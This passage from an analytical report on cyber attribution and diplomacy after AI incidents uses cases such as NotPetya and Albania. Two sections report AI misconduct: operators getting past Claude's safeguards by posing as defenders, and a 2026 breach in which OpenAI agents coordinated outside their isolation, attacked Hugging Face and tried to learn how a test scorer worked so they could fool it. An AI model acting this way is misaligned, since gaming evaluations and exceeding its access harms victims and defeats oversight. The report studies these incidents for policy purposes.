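Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and other allies joined them. The US Treasury cited the attack when it sanctioned Russian intelligence services a month later. In 2020 the European Union sanctioned the responsible unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers that same year, but Russia has not handed any of them over.

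The accusation also affected the victims' insurance claims. Zurich refused a claim of about $100 million from the food company Mondelez because the policy excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Insurers of the drug company Merck made a similar argument over losses of $1.4 billion. Western governments had just blamed a foreign military, which supported the insurers' argument. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack of this kind. Mondelez settled in 2022 and Merck in early 2024. In the meantime, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

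Public attribution can therefore cost a victim money. After an AI accident, it could instead help the victim recover money, since a credible finding that no state was involved would make it harder for an insurer to call the accident an act of war.

Some of the responses to both attacks depended on diplomacy. The joint statements and European sanctions required contact between governments, but the United States could bring charges and impose its own sanctions under American law alone. None of these responses stopped either attack or repaired the affected computers.

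### The espionage campaign of 2025

A private company made the first prominent accusation against a state over an attack that AI had largely carried out. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. They got around Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of a security firm running defensive tests.

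Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted authorities. It assessed "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report doesn't set out the evidence.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the next day that he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A denial was predictable, but Anthropic had made it easy by not disclosing all its evidence pointing to China. Its representative, Klein, told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, about some of that evidence but said he could not divulge the rest.

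Independent specialists also complained about Anthropic's report. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticizes the lack of indicators of compromise, which other organizations could have used to look for the same intruders. A consultant quoted by The Stack found no indicator or "attribution hint". BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that other researchers doubted how autonomous the attack had been. Anthropic also had to correct its summary within a day, because it had said the AI made thousands of requests per second when the true rate was often several per second.

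Anthropic's report was supposed to help defenders, so it can fairly be criticised for leaving out indicators of compromise. But those indicators would probably not have settled whether China was responsible, because the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and investigators had little custom code to compare with that of known groups. To show who sponsored the campaign, Anthropic would have had to publish something about the people behind the accounts, which could reveal how it catches such users and might also raise privacy problems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, reports only a "likely China nexus", which seems a reasonable reading of the public evidence.

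The case also shows that when attackers use AI, its developer holds more of the evidence. Anthropic could see what the operators asked for and when, which investigators of a normal intrusion almost never can. Investigators still need to check its records against the victims' systems, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic (2026) gave a little more detail about a later Russian operation. It described an operator who spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and said that its attribution fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence.

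### What joint attribution adds

When several governments name the same culprit, the finding is stronger than if only one had done so, provided they collected their own intelligence. If Britain, Canada and Australia are all relying on the same American intelligence, their three statements count as only one piece of evidence.

A Dutch case from 2018 shows how contact between intelligence services can help. On 11 April British intelligence warned the Netherlands that Russians might be trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Two days later Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU in a car near its headquarters, with the hacking equipment inside. Without the warning the Dutch might have missed them. However, this contact came before any damage, so the case is better evidence about prevention than about the aftermath.

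The Dutch then waited until 4 October to tell the public, 174 days after they had caught the men. They almost certainly did not need that time to identify the men. Egloff and Smeets note that the secrecy held, so the Dutch could choose when to go public and coordinate with other governments. They also warn that joint statements take diplomatic preparation and can delay attribution, although close intelligence partners have learned to prepare them faster.

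Smaller countries may benefit from waiting to make an accusation jointly, because this makes it harder to single one of them out for punishment and can provide a basis for sanctions. But a joint accusation may have to be weaker. When the allies spoke about the Microsoft Exchange attacks, the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's security ministry, while the European Union said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory and urged Beijing to deal with it. European governments could appeal in this way to due diligence, a state's duty to act against harmful activity on its territory, without agreeing on who had given the orders.

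Joint attribution does little to persuade the accused. In August 2025 Spain's intelligence service joined American and other agencies in an advisory about Chinese hacking of networks worldwide. When a Spanish newspaper asked about it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China fights hacking and opposes "spreading disinformation out of political agenda" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). After an AI accident between rivals, the accused state would probably dismiss a statement by the other side's allies in the same way. Chatham House recommends joint attribution after AI crises but also notes that the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 damaged later cooperation.

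### An independent attribution body

In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), published by the American research organization RAND, Davis and colleagues recommended a global consortium of technical experts and academics that would investigate major incidents when victims asked, and publish its methods and findings. Governments would have no formal role, so that nobody could dismiss the findings as one state's propaganda. Egloff similarly argues that public attributions often lack transparency and verifiability, and that more trust would require international mechanisms. The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs summarizes his paper in *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents*.

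The consortium would lack access to the best evidence, which is secret. An agency that has tapped a foreign general's phone, for example, will not share the recording with academics. Without such sources, the consortium might identify the machines and perhaps the operators, but not the sponsor, whose identity governments argue about most. It would also depend on victims who may prefer not to discuss their security. No such consortium has taken on the role that RAND envisaged.

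Companies have shown, though, that outsiders can learn a good deal about who is responsible. Rid and Buchanan drew almost all their examples from published company reports, and CrowdStrike needed only registration records and a photo album to trace hackers to a Chinese army building. Governments could also disclose more without revealing everything. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* argues for "reasonable transparency", in which a state explains the reasoning behind an accusation but withholds some details.

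An independent body may be better at investigating AI accidents than espionage. The developer would hold the most important records, and would have a reason to open them if it wanted to prove its innocence. Outside experts could read the transcript, rerun the task and report whether anything in the agent's instructions called for a break-in. They could not rule out an unrecorded conversation or records that the company had withheld. Still, a rival government would have more reason to listen to the experts than to the company, particularly if it had helped choose them.

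### Whether naming changes behaviour

Exposure disrupts hackers for a while. In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant published a report identifying a group it called APT1 as a Chinese army unit. The group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until almost 160 days after publication. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying tool, shut it down within an hour of a report by the Russian firm Kaspersky. Other groups reacted less, and one moved its servers to Hong Kong and continued operating.

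According to Rid and Buchanan, Kaspersky's reports on two other operations, Miniduke and Icefog, named no suspected culprit or country, and the intruders retreated anyway. They probably did so because the reports had shown defenders what to look for, which made the intruders' tools useless. This matters for the value of diplomacy because it means a company can disrupt an operation by exposing it, without any government accusing another.

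Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which similarly found that the disclosures forced the groups to pause but "unequivocally failed" if they were supposed to deter similar behaviour. The unit behind NotPetya fits this finding, since security researchers and Ukrainian officials caught it trying to black out part of Ukraine in April 2022, less than two years after the American charges.

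Public accusations can also encourage imitation. Egloff and Smeets report that some analysts think attention to Russia's online influence campaigns encouraged Iran to expand its own. China now makes public accusations too. Fortune (2025) reports that in October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its national time centre, starting with staff phones in 2022. If both sides routinely publish accusations that the other denies, a true one becomes harder to recognize.

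Most of this evidence concerns spies and saboteurs who expected to get away with it and whose governments protected them. A careless AI company has customers, insurers and regulators, so public blame could hurt it much more than it hurts an intelligence service. But that harm would come from publishing the company's name, which a regulator, a victim or the company itself can do without waiting for a foreign ministry.

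## Preventing retaliation for an accident or against the wrong state

An AI company that is publicly blamed can lose customers. A government that believes another state attacked it can respond more harshly, with sanctions, a cyberattack of its own or an air strike. It can do so long after the incident has ended, and it may target a state that did nothing.

A false flag can lead a country to retaliate against the wrong state. American authorities say that Russia's GRU attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea from North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was easy to suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) discusses this case and also describes how people can mistake a harmless test for an attack. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian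 hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

The same confusion could arise between armed forces. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. Chinese officers tracking it would not know that nobody had ordered its movements.

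Governments also have reason to doubt claims that an incident was an accident. For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence for breakdowns in their uranium centrifuges. The cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel had aimed at the machines.

Public anger can push a government to respond before it knows whether the incident was an accident or which state was responsible. Voters see the damage at once, but evidence about who caused it may take months to gather. Leaders who wait look weak immediately, and if they retaliate against the wrong country, they may not find out until much later.

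### When retaliation is worth the risk

Suppose a government believes that its suspect is guilty with probability *p*. Retaliating against a guilty state gains it *B*, and retaliating against an innocent one costs it *C*. Doing nothing gains and costs nothing. The expected gain from retaliating is then

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

and retaliation is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Rearranging gives

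*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so the government does not need to measure either exactly. Suppose *B* is 1 and *C* is 4, meaning that a mistake does four times as much harm as a correct response does good. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.80.

A government that is 85 percent sure should therefore act now if it expects to learn nothing more. In 100 such crises, it would gain 85 from the 85 times it was right and lose 60 from the 15 times it was wrong, for a net gain of 25.

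Now suppose the suspect's government hands over a log suggesting that an AI agent acted without orders. How much this should change the first government's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing such a log if the suspect is guilty divided by the chance if the suspect is innocent. Let the ratio be 1/6. The first government can update its odds of guilt by multiplying them by this ratio. A probability of 0.85 means odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.67 to 1. Multiplying by 1/6 gives odds of about 0.94 to 1, or a probability of about 0.49.

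If the government puts the probability of its suspect's guilt at 0.49, retaliation is a very bad bet. If it retaliated in 100 crises like this one, it would lose about 157 more than it gained. Evidence can therefore be a good reason to hold back even when it falls far short of proving the suspect innocent.

The government does not know in advance whether such evidence will turn up. Suppose an innocent suspect could produce it 90 percent of the time and a guilty one 15 percent of the time, which gives the same ratio of 1/6. The table compares two policies over 1,000 crises in which the government initially puts the probability of guilt at 85 percent.

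| | Retaliate at once | Wait, and hold back if the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty states punished | 850 | about 720 |
| Innocent states punished | 150 | 15 |
| Net gain | 250 | about 660 |

Waiting lets about 130 guilty states escape but spares 135 innocent ones, and sparing an innocent state is worth four times as much as punishing a guilty one. Delay also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Evidence may disappear, the culprit can prepare for retaliation, and a late response may look unconnected to the attack. With these numbers, though, acting at once would be better only if delay removed more than half the value of a correct response.

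Delay is usually most harmful during the acute phase. According to Baliga and colleagues, retaliation can disrupt an ongoing attack, build a reputation that discourages later ones, or satisfy a desire for vengeance. Containment removes the first reason to retaliate. If that halves *B* in the example, the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.89, and a suspicion of 0.85 is no longer enough.

Public pressure has the opposite effect. A leader who would gain politically from a strong response may treat *B* as 2 when the country gains only 1. The leader's threshold is then about 0.67, so at 70 percent suspicion the leader would benefit from retaliating even though it would harm the country.

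### Why a suspect's own evidence counts for less

A guilty government would also want its attack to look like an accident. If it can forge a log, or release only the harmless part of one, its evidence will look much like an innocent government's. The likelihood ratio will then be closer to 1, and at 1 the accuser can't learn anything from the log about whether the attack was deliberate.

Reassurance is most useful to a government in doubt. If its suspicion is only just above the threshold, even evidence it discounts can prevent a mistake. In the example, any ratio below about 0.71 brings 0.85 under 0.80, so the accuser would have reason to hold back even if it thought a guilty suspect would produce the log two-thirds as often as an innocent one. If it started 99 percent sure, a ratio of 1/6 would still leave it 94 percent sure, so reassurance is nearly useless once a government has made up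 its mind.

A suspected state can make its evidence more convincing by giving up control of it. It could let the accuser's engineers choose which records to open, or ask outsiders to judge, as Russia and Britain did after the Dogger Bank shooting of 1904. It could also admit something embarrassing that a forger would have left out. Governments would need to be in contact to agree on who gets access and what they may look at. A leader's assurance over a hotline is weaker evidence because it is easy to give.

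The accuser can also choose a milder response. Mistakenly expelling diplomats does less harm than mistakenly bombing a data centre. If the mild response gains 1 when the accusation is correct and loses 1 when it is mistaken, a probability of guilt above 0.50 is enough to justify it. This is one reason governments protest, expel diplomats and impose sanctions on evidence they would consider too weak for a military strike.

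### When attackers know the rule

A state deciding whether to attack will consider how likely its victim is to blame it, so the suspect's guilt can depend on how the accuser behaves, which the discussion so far has left out. Baliga and colleagues modeled this problem with several potential attackers and one defender.

In the model, chance gives at most one potential attacker an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender estimates how likely each suspect is to have attacked, given the signal and how often each one tends to attack, and retaliates if the expected gain is positive. This rule is the threshold above, with *B* and *C* scaled to add up to 1.

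The main result is that one aggressive state makes the others more aggressive. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender will suspect North Korea more after every incident and suspect everyone else less. Other states then run less risk of retaliation, so they also attack more often. By the same logic, states that already have a bad reputation are the best to imitate in a false flag operation.

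Only some improvements in information strengthen deterrence. The defender deters more attacks if it reduces false alarms or detects more attacks whose perpetrators it can identify. But it does better to miss an attack altogether than to detect it and be too unsure of the culprit to respond.

Other improvements can backfire. In one example, Iran is the defender and needs to be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, but an attack that looks Israeli is 76 percent likely to be Israeli, just enough for Iran to respond. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. It can no longer tell which of the two states is behind an apparently Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks more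 often, which also makes Iran less sure that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli. Iran ends up retaliating against neither state, and both attack at every opportunity.

In a second example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence now makes guilt less likely, so the United States becomes more hesitant to retaliate for any attack without it. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter, even though the United States has better information in the strict statistical sense, since it could always ignore the snippet.

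Neither example supports keeping an innocent state's evidence secret. In this model, an AI accident is closest to a false alarm, because no government decided to attack. If governments can clear up accidents without making real attacks harder to recognize, that should prevent mistaken retaliation. It should also deter deliberate attacks better, because the remaining alarms are more likely to be real and the defender can respond to them with more confidence. This benefit disappears if attackers learn to pass off their operations as accidents.

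The model also leaves out some of what matters after an accident. It ends when the defender retaliates, so it doesn't include the other state striking back. A threat of retaliation also cannot deter an event that no government chose, though it might persuade a government to supervise its AI companies more closely.

Baliga and colleagues recommend that defenders decide in advance how they will retaliate. A defender that can commit to its policy should threaten to retaliate more often after some kinds of attack, but it may do better to retaliate less often when it is especially unclear who attacked. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, written for a wider audience, they warn that answering every cyberattack with "a big cudgel" risks hitting the wrong party and escalating into a catastrophic conflict. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*,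 Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find that a defender unsure who its attackers are can sometimes deter them by signalling that it is able to retaliate.

Allies who decide together whether to retaliate face a similar trade-off, because a voting rule that makes retaliation more credible can also make it more likely after a false alarm. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) treats a coalition's vote as a test that can miss a real attack or mistake a false alarm for one. In the model, a coalition of four that decides by majority retaliates with an average probability of about 0.92 across scenarios. An adversary would then attack only if it stood to gain about 11.5 times what it would lose from retaliation.

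### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over UN weapons inspections, and the intrusions came through Abu Dhabi. In an investigation called Solar Sunrise, the department at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues, drawing on published histories, write that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel.

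The route through Abu Dhabi was weak evidence against Iraq. Suspicion rested largely on the timing, because Iraq had an obvious reason to disrupt American preparations. In terms of the rule, the crisis had raised the probability of Iraqi guilt before anyone examined the logs. An AI agent that strayed into a military network during a standoff would raise the same suspicion.

The case is good evidence that officials can blame the wrong state in a crisis, but only weak evidence that diplomacy can correct them. Investigators corrected the mistake by finding the teenagers. A denial from Baghdad would have achieved little, because American officials would have expected one whether or not Iraq was guilty. Cooperation with Israel helped deal with the suspect there, but that was police work between friendly governments. It's hard to say how close the intrusions came to causing a military response,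 because Washington was already considering strikes for another reason.

### The Qatar News Agency hack, 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, hackers posted fake quotes from the emir of Qatar, favourable to Iran and Hamas, on the website and Twitter feed of the state news agency. Qatar's government said at once that the site had been hacked, according to *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018) by its Government Communications Office. The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites* reports the government's claim that it sent out alerts within 45 minutes.

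Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* adds that the emir attended the military ceremony where he supposedly spoke, but that many witnesses confirmed he gave no speech. Saudi and Emirati media insisted the report was true. On 5 June, 12 days after the hack, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar.

Qatar investigated with help from Britain's National Crime Agency and the FBI. Its interior ministry said later that month that the investigation had confirmed the hack, but the blockade continued. The two agencies were working under existing cooperation agreements, so Qatar did not have to negotiate for their help during the crisis.

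In July the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed American intelligence officials, that the UAE had orchestrated the hack. Firstpost's *US intelligence* (2017) carries the Associated Press account of that report. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. Anwar Gargash, an Emirati minister, called the story untrue, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017). No government has published evidence that would settle the matter.

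Qatar's evidence failed even though it came quickly and two respected foreign agencies had helped to gather it. The threshold formula suggests why. It assumes that a government loses something by punishing an innocent state. The four governments had older complaints about Qatar, including its relations with Iran, its support for Islamist movements and the broadcaster Al Jazeera. If they wanted to punish Qatar anyway, they would lose little by being wrong about the quotes. As that loss, *C*, falls to zero, so does the threshold, and then no evidence of innocence is enough. If the American officials were right, one of the four already knew that the quotes were false.

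The blockade ended in January 2021, when the Gulf leaders signed a declaration at Al-Ula in Saudi Arabia after mediation by Kuwait and the United States. Diplomacy deserves some credit, since the parties could hardly have reopened their borders and embassies without an agreement. But the settlement took more than three and a half years, and it concerned the wider quarrel, so the parties did not need to agree on who had hacked the news agency.

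An AI system could now produce a much more convincing fake than a few lines of text on a website. A channel for quick denials would help if the other government had misunderstood, but not if it was looking for a pretext.

### Iran and Albania, 2022

Albania's government was right to blame Iran for a cyberattack, as far as anyone outside Iran can tell, but its response still led to more attacks. Albania shelters around 3,000 people associated with the Mujahideen-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group. *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a joint advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that Iranian state hackers entered Albanian government networks about 14 months before they did any visible damage, and that they read and copied email for about a year.

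On 15 July 2022 attackers encrypted files and wiped disks. Albania, which provides 95 percent of its government services online, had to close its online services for a time. A group calling itself Homeland Justice claimed responsibility and published stolen documents.

CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, an entry in a legal database from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists possible motives for the operation. In their ransom note, the hackers complained about taxes spent on "DURRES terrorists", and an event affiliated with the MEK was due to take place near Durrës the following week. The operation may also have been revenge, as the group's logo alluded to Predatory Sparrow, which had claimed attacks on Iranian railways, steelmakers and state television. Some of the Albanian targets were equivalents of Iranian institutions hit in operations linked to the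 MEK, which denied involvement in the television hack.

If Iran's motive was revenge, it was itself retaliating against the wrong state, or at least one only remotely involved. Albania had taken in the MEK, but nothing in the public record shows that the Albanian government attacked Iran.

On 7 September, 54 days after the attack, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran and cut diplomatic relations. No country had done this over a cyberattack before. Iranian embassy staff had 24 hours to leave, and the United States Institute of Peace reports that they appeared to be burning documents in a barrel. Iran denied involvement. NATO supported Albania the next day, and on 9 September the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister.

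The second wave of attacks came that same day, according to CCDCOE. It hit the police system that records people entering and leaving Albania. The authorities had to suspend the system, which caused queues at the border. The Middle East Institute's *Iran's Balkan front* dates this attack a day later and reports that the hackers released the stolen information over the following weeks.

American officials connected the second wave to Albania's response. One version of the FBI and CISA advisory says only that the attacks "followed closely after" the public attribution and the break in relations, but MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the agencies as saying the attacks were "likely done in retaliation" for both.

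The timing makes retaliation plausible, but it does not show that Iran would have left Albania alone if Rama had said nothing. Accounts linked to Homeland Justice had been publishing Albanian documents from late July to mid-August, before Albania cut relations with Iran. The dispute over the MEK also remained unresolved. The break probably affected the timing and target of the second attack more than it affected whether Iran remained hostile.

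More attacks followed in later years. The Record lists the national airline, telecommunications firms and the statistics agency among the targets that Homeland Justice has claimed. Albania's parliament reported an intrusion on 10 March 2026, after the group said it had stolen lawmakers' data, according to Arab News' *Iran-linked hackers claim cyberattack on Albanian parliament* (2026). By then Albania had backed American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Tirana Times' *Albanian Parliament Under Cyberattack Linked to Iran* (2026) cites Albanian security experts who think such attacks can serve as both retaliation and warning. In June 2026, Rama again accused Tehran of a campaign of cyberterrorism, according to Рудич's *Публичная перепалка* (2026).

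Albania had good reasons to name Iran. Its people knew that public services had failed, and its allies offered support. But in the threshold rule, *B* is the gain after the other side has replied, which a victim can easily overestimate. Even a government certain of the culprit should hold back if it expects the reply to do more harm than its own response does good.

### What governments calmed and what they made worse

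The clearest success for diplomacy among the three cases is the end of the Qatar blockade. Albania's talks with its allies may also have had a calming effect. Albania considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but decided against it. Political support and technical help may have made a milder response easier to defend at home. But Albania might have made the same choice without them, because an attack that killed nobody was a weak basis for collective defence.

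In the Qatar case, four governments used diplomatic tools to do the damage. They coordinated their break with Qatar, and once all four had committed publicly, each would have found it awkward to back down alone. A joint response can therefore make a false accusation look widely accepted.

Albania's break with Iran also closed the embassies, so the two governments would have to use intermediaries to explain an accident or discuss a ceasefire. Iran had little interest in explaining itself in 2022, so losing direct contact probably did little immediate harm. It could do more harm between rivals with powerful AI systems, because the accused state might later need to report a stray agent. An injured government could expel some diplomats but keep a technical channel open for such reports.

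Private contact has an advantage over public accusation because a suspected state can hand over embarrassing records without appearing to give in, and the accuser can drop its suspicion without admitting that it nearly made a mistake.

### Do cyber incidents escalate at all?

Many scholars would say that the worry about retaliation is exaggerated. States have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. If governments rarely overreact, there is little retaliation for diplomacy to prevent after an AI incident.

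The best-known evidence comes from *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018), which uses a dataset of 192 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. The dataset records each incident's attacker, target and severity, and whether the attacker wanted to disrupt, spy or do lasting damage. Targets seldom made concessions, and their responses mostly stayed limited. Rivals tended to use hacking as one more way of competing below the level of war.

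*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) explains why cyberattacks might not lead to escalation. A serious cyberattack usually depends on access that takes a long time to gain, so a government cannot always retaliate immediately with a larger one. The effects are hard to predict and seldom violent. Secrecy also lets leaders ignore an attack or respond quietly. A cyber operation can also replace a more dangerous response. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and reportedly approved a cyberattack instead.

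Exceptions tend to occur during existing fighting. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the hacking did not start the violence.

The objection is strong for ordinary cyber operations, and the three cases mostly fit it. Solar Sunrise did not lead to a strike on Iraq, and Albania expelled Iranian diplomats. Qatar suffered a long blockade but no invasion.

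Still, the figures cannot rule out a small risk. Even if none of 192 incidents caused a war, that record would be consistent with up to about a 1.6 percent chance of war per incident, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it assumes that the incidents were independent and equally risky. A risk too small to notice in 192 cases could matter if AI agents made incidents much more common.

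Autonomous agents would also weaken some of the reasons for restraint. A state that hacks a rival can choose its targets and stop before it does too much damage, and the record has been peaceful partly because attackers did so. When an agent exceeds its instructions, nobody has chosen how far it should go. Preparation also slows attacks less than it used to. Iran's hackers were inside Albania's networks for about 14 months before they attacked, whereas OpenAI's agents needed only hours at Hugging Face.

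Incidents may also be harder to keep secret, because a minister cannot quietly ignore a breach that a company has announced. But the company may admit responsibility in its announcement, which spies never do.

AI may make it easier or harder to identify the right culprit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI could help investigators analyze large amounts of complex information, but that attribution may get harder if many attackers use similar tools or if an AI system imitates another attacker's style. Investigators who captured an attacking agent could study how it makes decisions, although they would learn less if the attacker could still update it.

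Other reasons for restraint should also apply to AI incidents. The known AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and people still decide whether to retaliate. A government that gave this decision to an automated system, or to a commander with orders to respond at once, would lose the time needed for evidence of innocence to arrive. Restraint would also be harder if an agent caused deaths or disabled warning systems during a military crisis, and the data from 2000 to 2014 are little guide to how governments would react.

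## Sharing evidence across borders

Evidence that an incident was an accident can restrain an injured government only if that government sees it. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on a private company's computers, often in another country, and the company may have commercial or legal reasons to keep it there.

### What an AI incident leaves behind

The most informative record is usually the agent's transcript. It contains the instructions the model received, the reasoning it wrote out before acting (its chain of thought), the commands it issued and their results. Investigators can check the transcript against network logs, which list the machines the agent contacted, and against the victim's own records. If they also have the exact model and its settings, they can rerun the task.

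| Evidence | Who holds it | How soon it may be lost | Why the holder may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Developer, or the customer running the agent | Within hours if the agent's workspace resets; otherwise when the holder deletes them | Raw reasoning could help competitors copy the model; transcripts may contain working attacks |
| Tool and network logs | Developer, cloud companies and any other service the agent used | Often weeks or months, as systems overwrite old entries; at once if an intruder deletes them | They expose internal networks and other customers' data |
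| Model version and settings | Developer | When the developer retrains or deletes the model | Trade secrets; a stolen copy could repeat the attack |
| Instructions | Developer or customer | Usually as soon as the transcript | They may prove an order or carelessness |
| Victim-side records | Victim and its hosting companies | Within days, if the victim wipes its servers | Passwords, personal data, unrepaired weaknesses and embarrassment |

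The instructions matter most when governments argue about responsibility, because they can show whether someone ordered a break-in. But they are short and easy to forge, so investigators would want to read them as part of the whole transcript.

Containment can destroy evidence. Wiping and rebuilding a compromised server removes the intruder but also erases the traces unless somebody copies the disk first. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal that invites criticism, Xiyue (2026) recommends that developers spend the first six hours securing logs, recording model versions and restricting access. They should start interpreting what happened only after that, because a company under public pressure will be tempted to settle on a convenient explanation.

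### Two halves of the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face's internal systems lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to it. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, some from two days before the attack on its internal systems began. The company says it reconstructed them from logs on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that the agents had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

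No human team could have read so many log entries quickly, so Hugging Face used AI to analyze them. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. A government investigating a foreign company's agents could run into the same filters, and it may not want to send its logs to another company from the same country.

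When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew an autonomous system had carried out the attack but not which model. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds detail about the 20 July exchange over stolen credentials that connected the two companies. OpenAI's staff had found the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled, among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had found the same account in its own investigation, along with the name of an OpenAI server, but had apparently not realized whose server it was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that OpenAI supplied information about the part of the incident that Hugging Face could not see.

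The match is better evidence than a confession alone, because each company collected its records separately. An injured government could use the same method deliberately by keeping some details of the intrusion secret and seeing whether the foreign company can supply them. A correct answer would confirm whose agents they were, but it would not show that they had acted without orders, since a guilty state would know the details too.

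### What outside investigators could see

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published a joint report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use. They read from around 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, examined over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

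The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

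Wijk and colleagues' finding about motive shows why transcripts matter. Hugging Face could tell from its own records that the agents were fairly careful. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write its reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. They had already worked out the correct answers by other means, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

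Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that anyone ordered the attack. Each agent was instructed to exploit one specified weakness in a test program and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in because they expected the results to help the other agents.

### What they could not check

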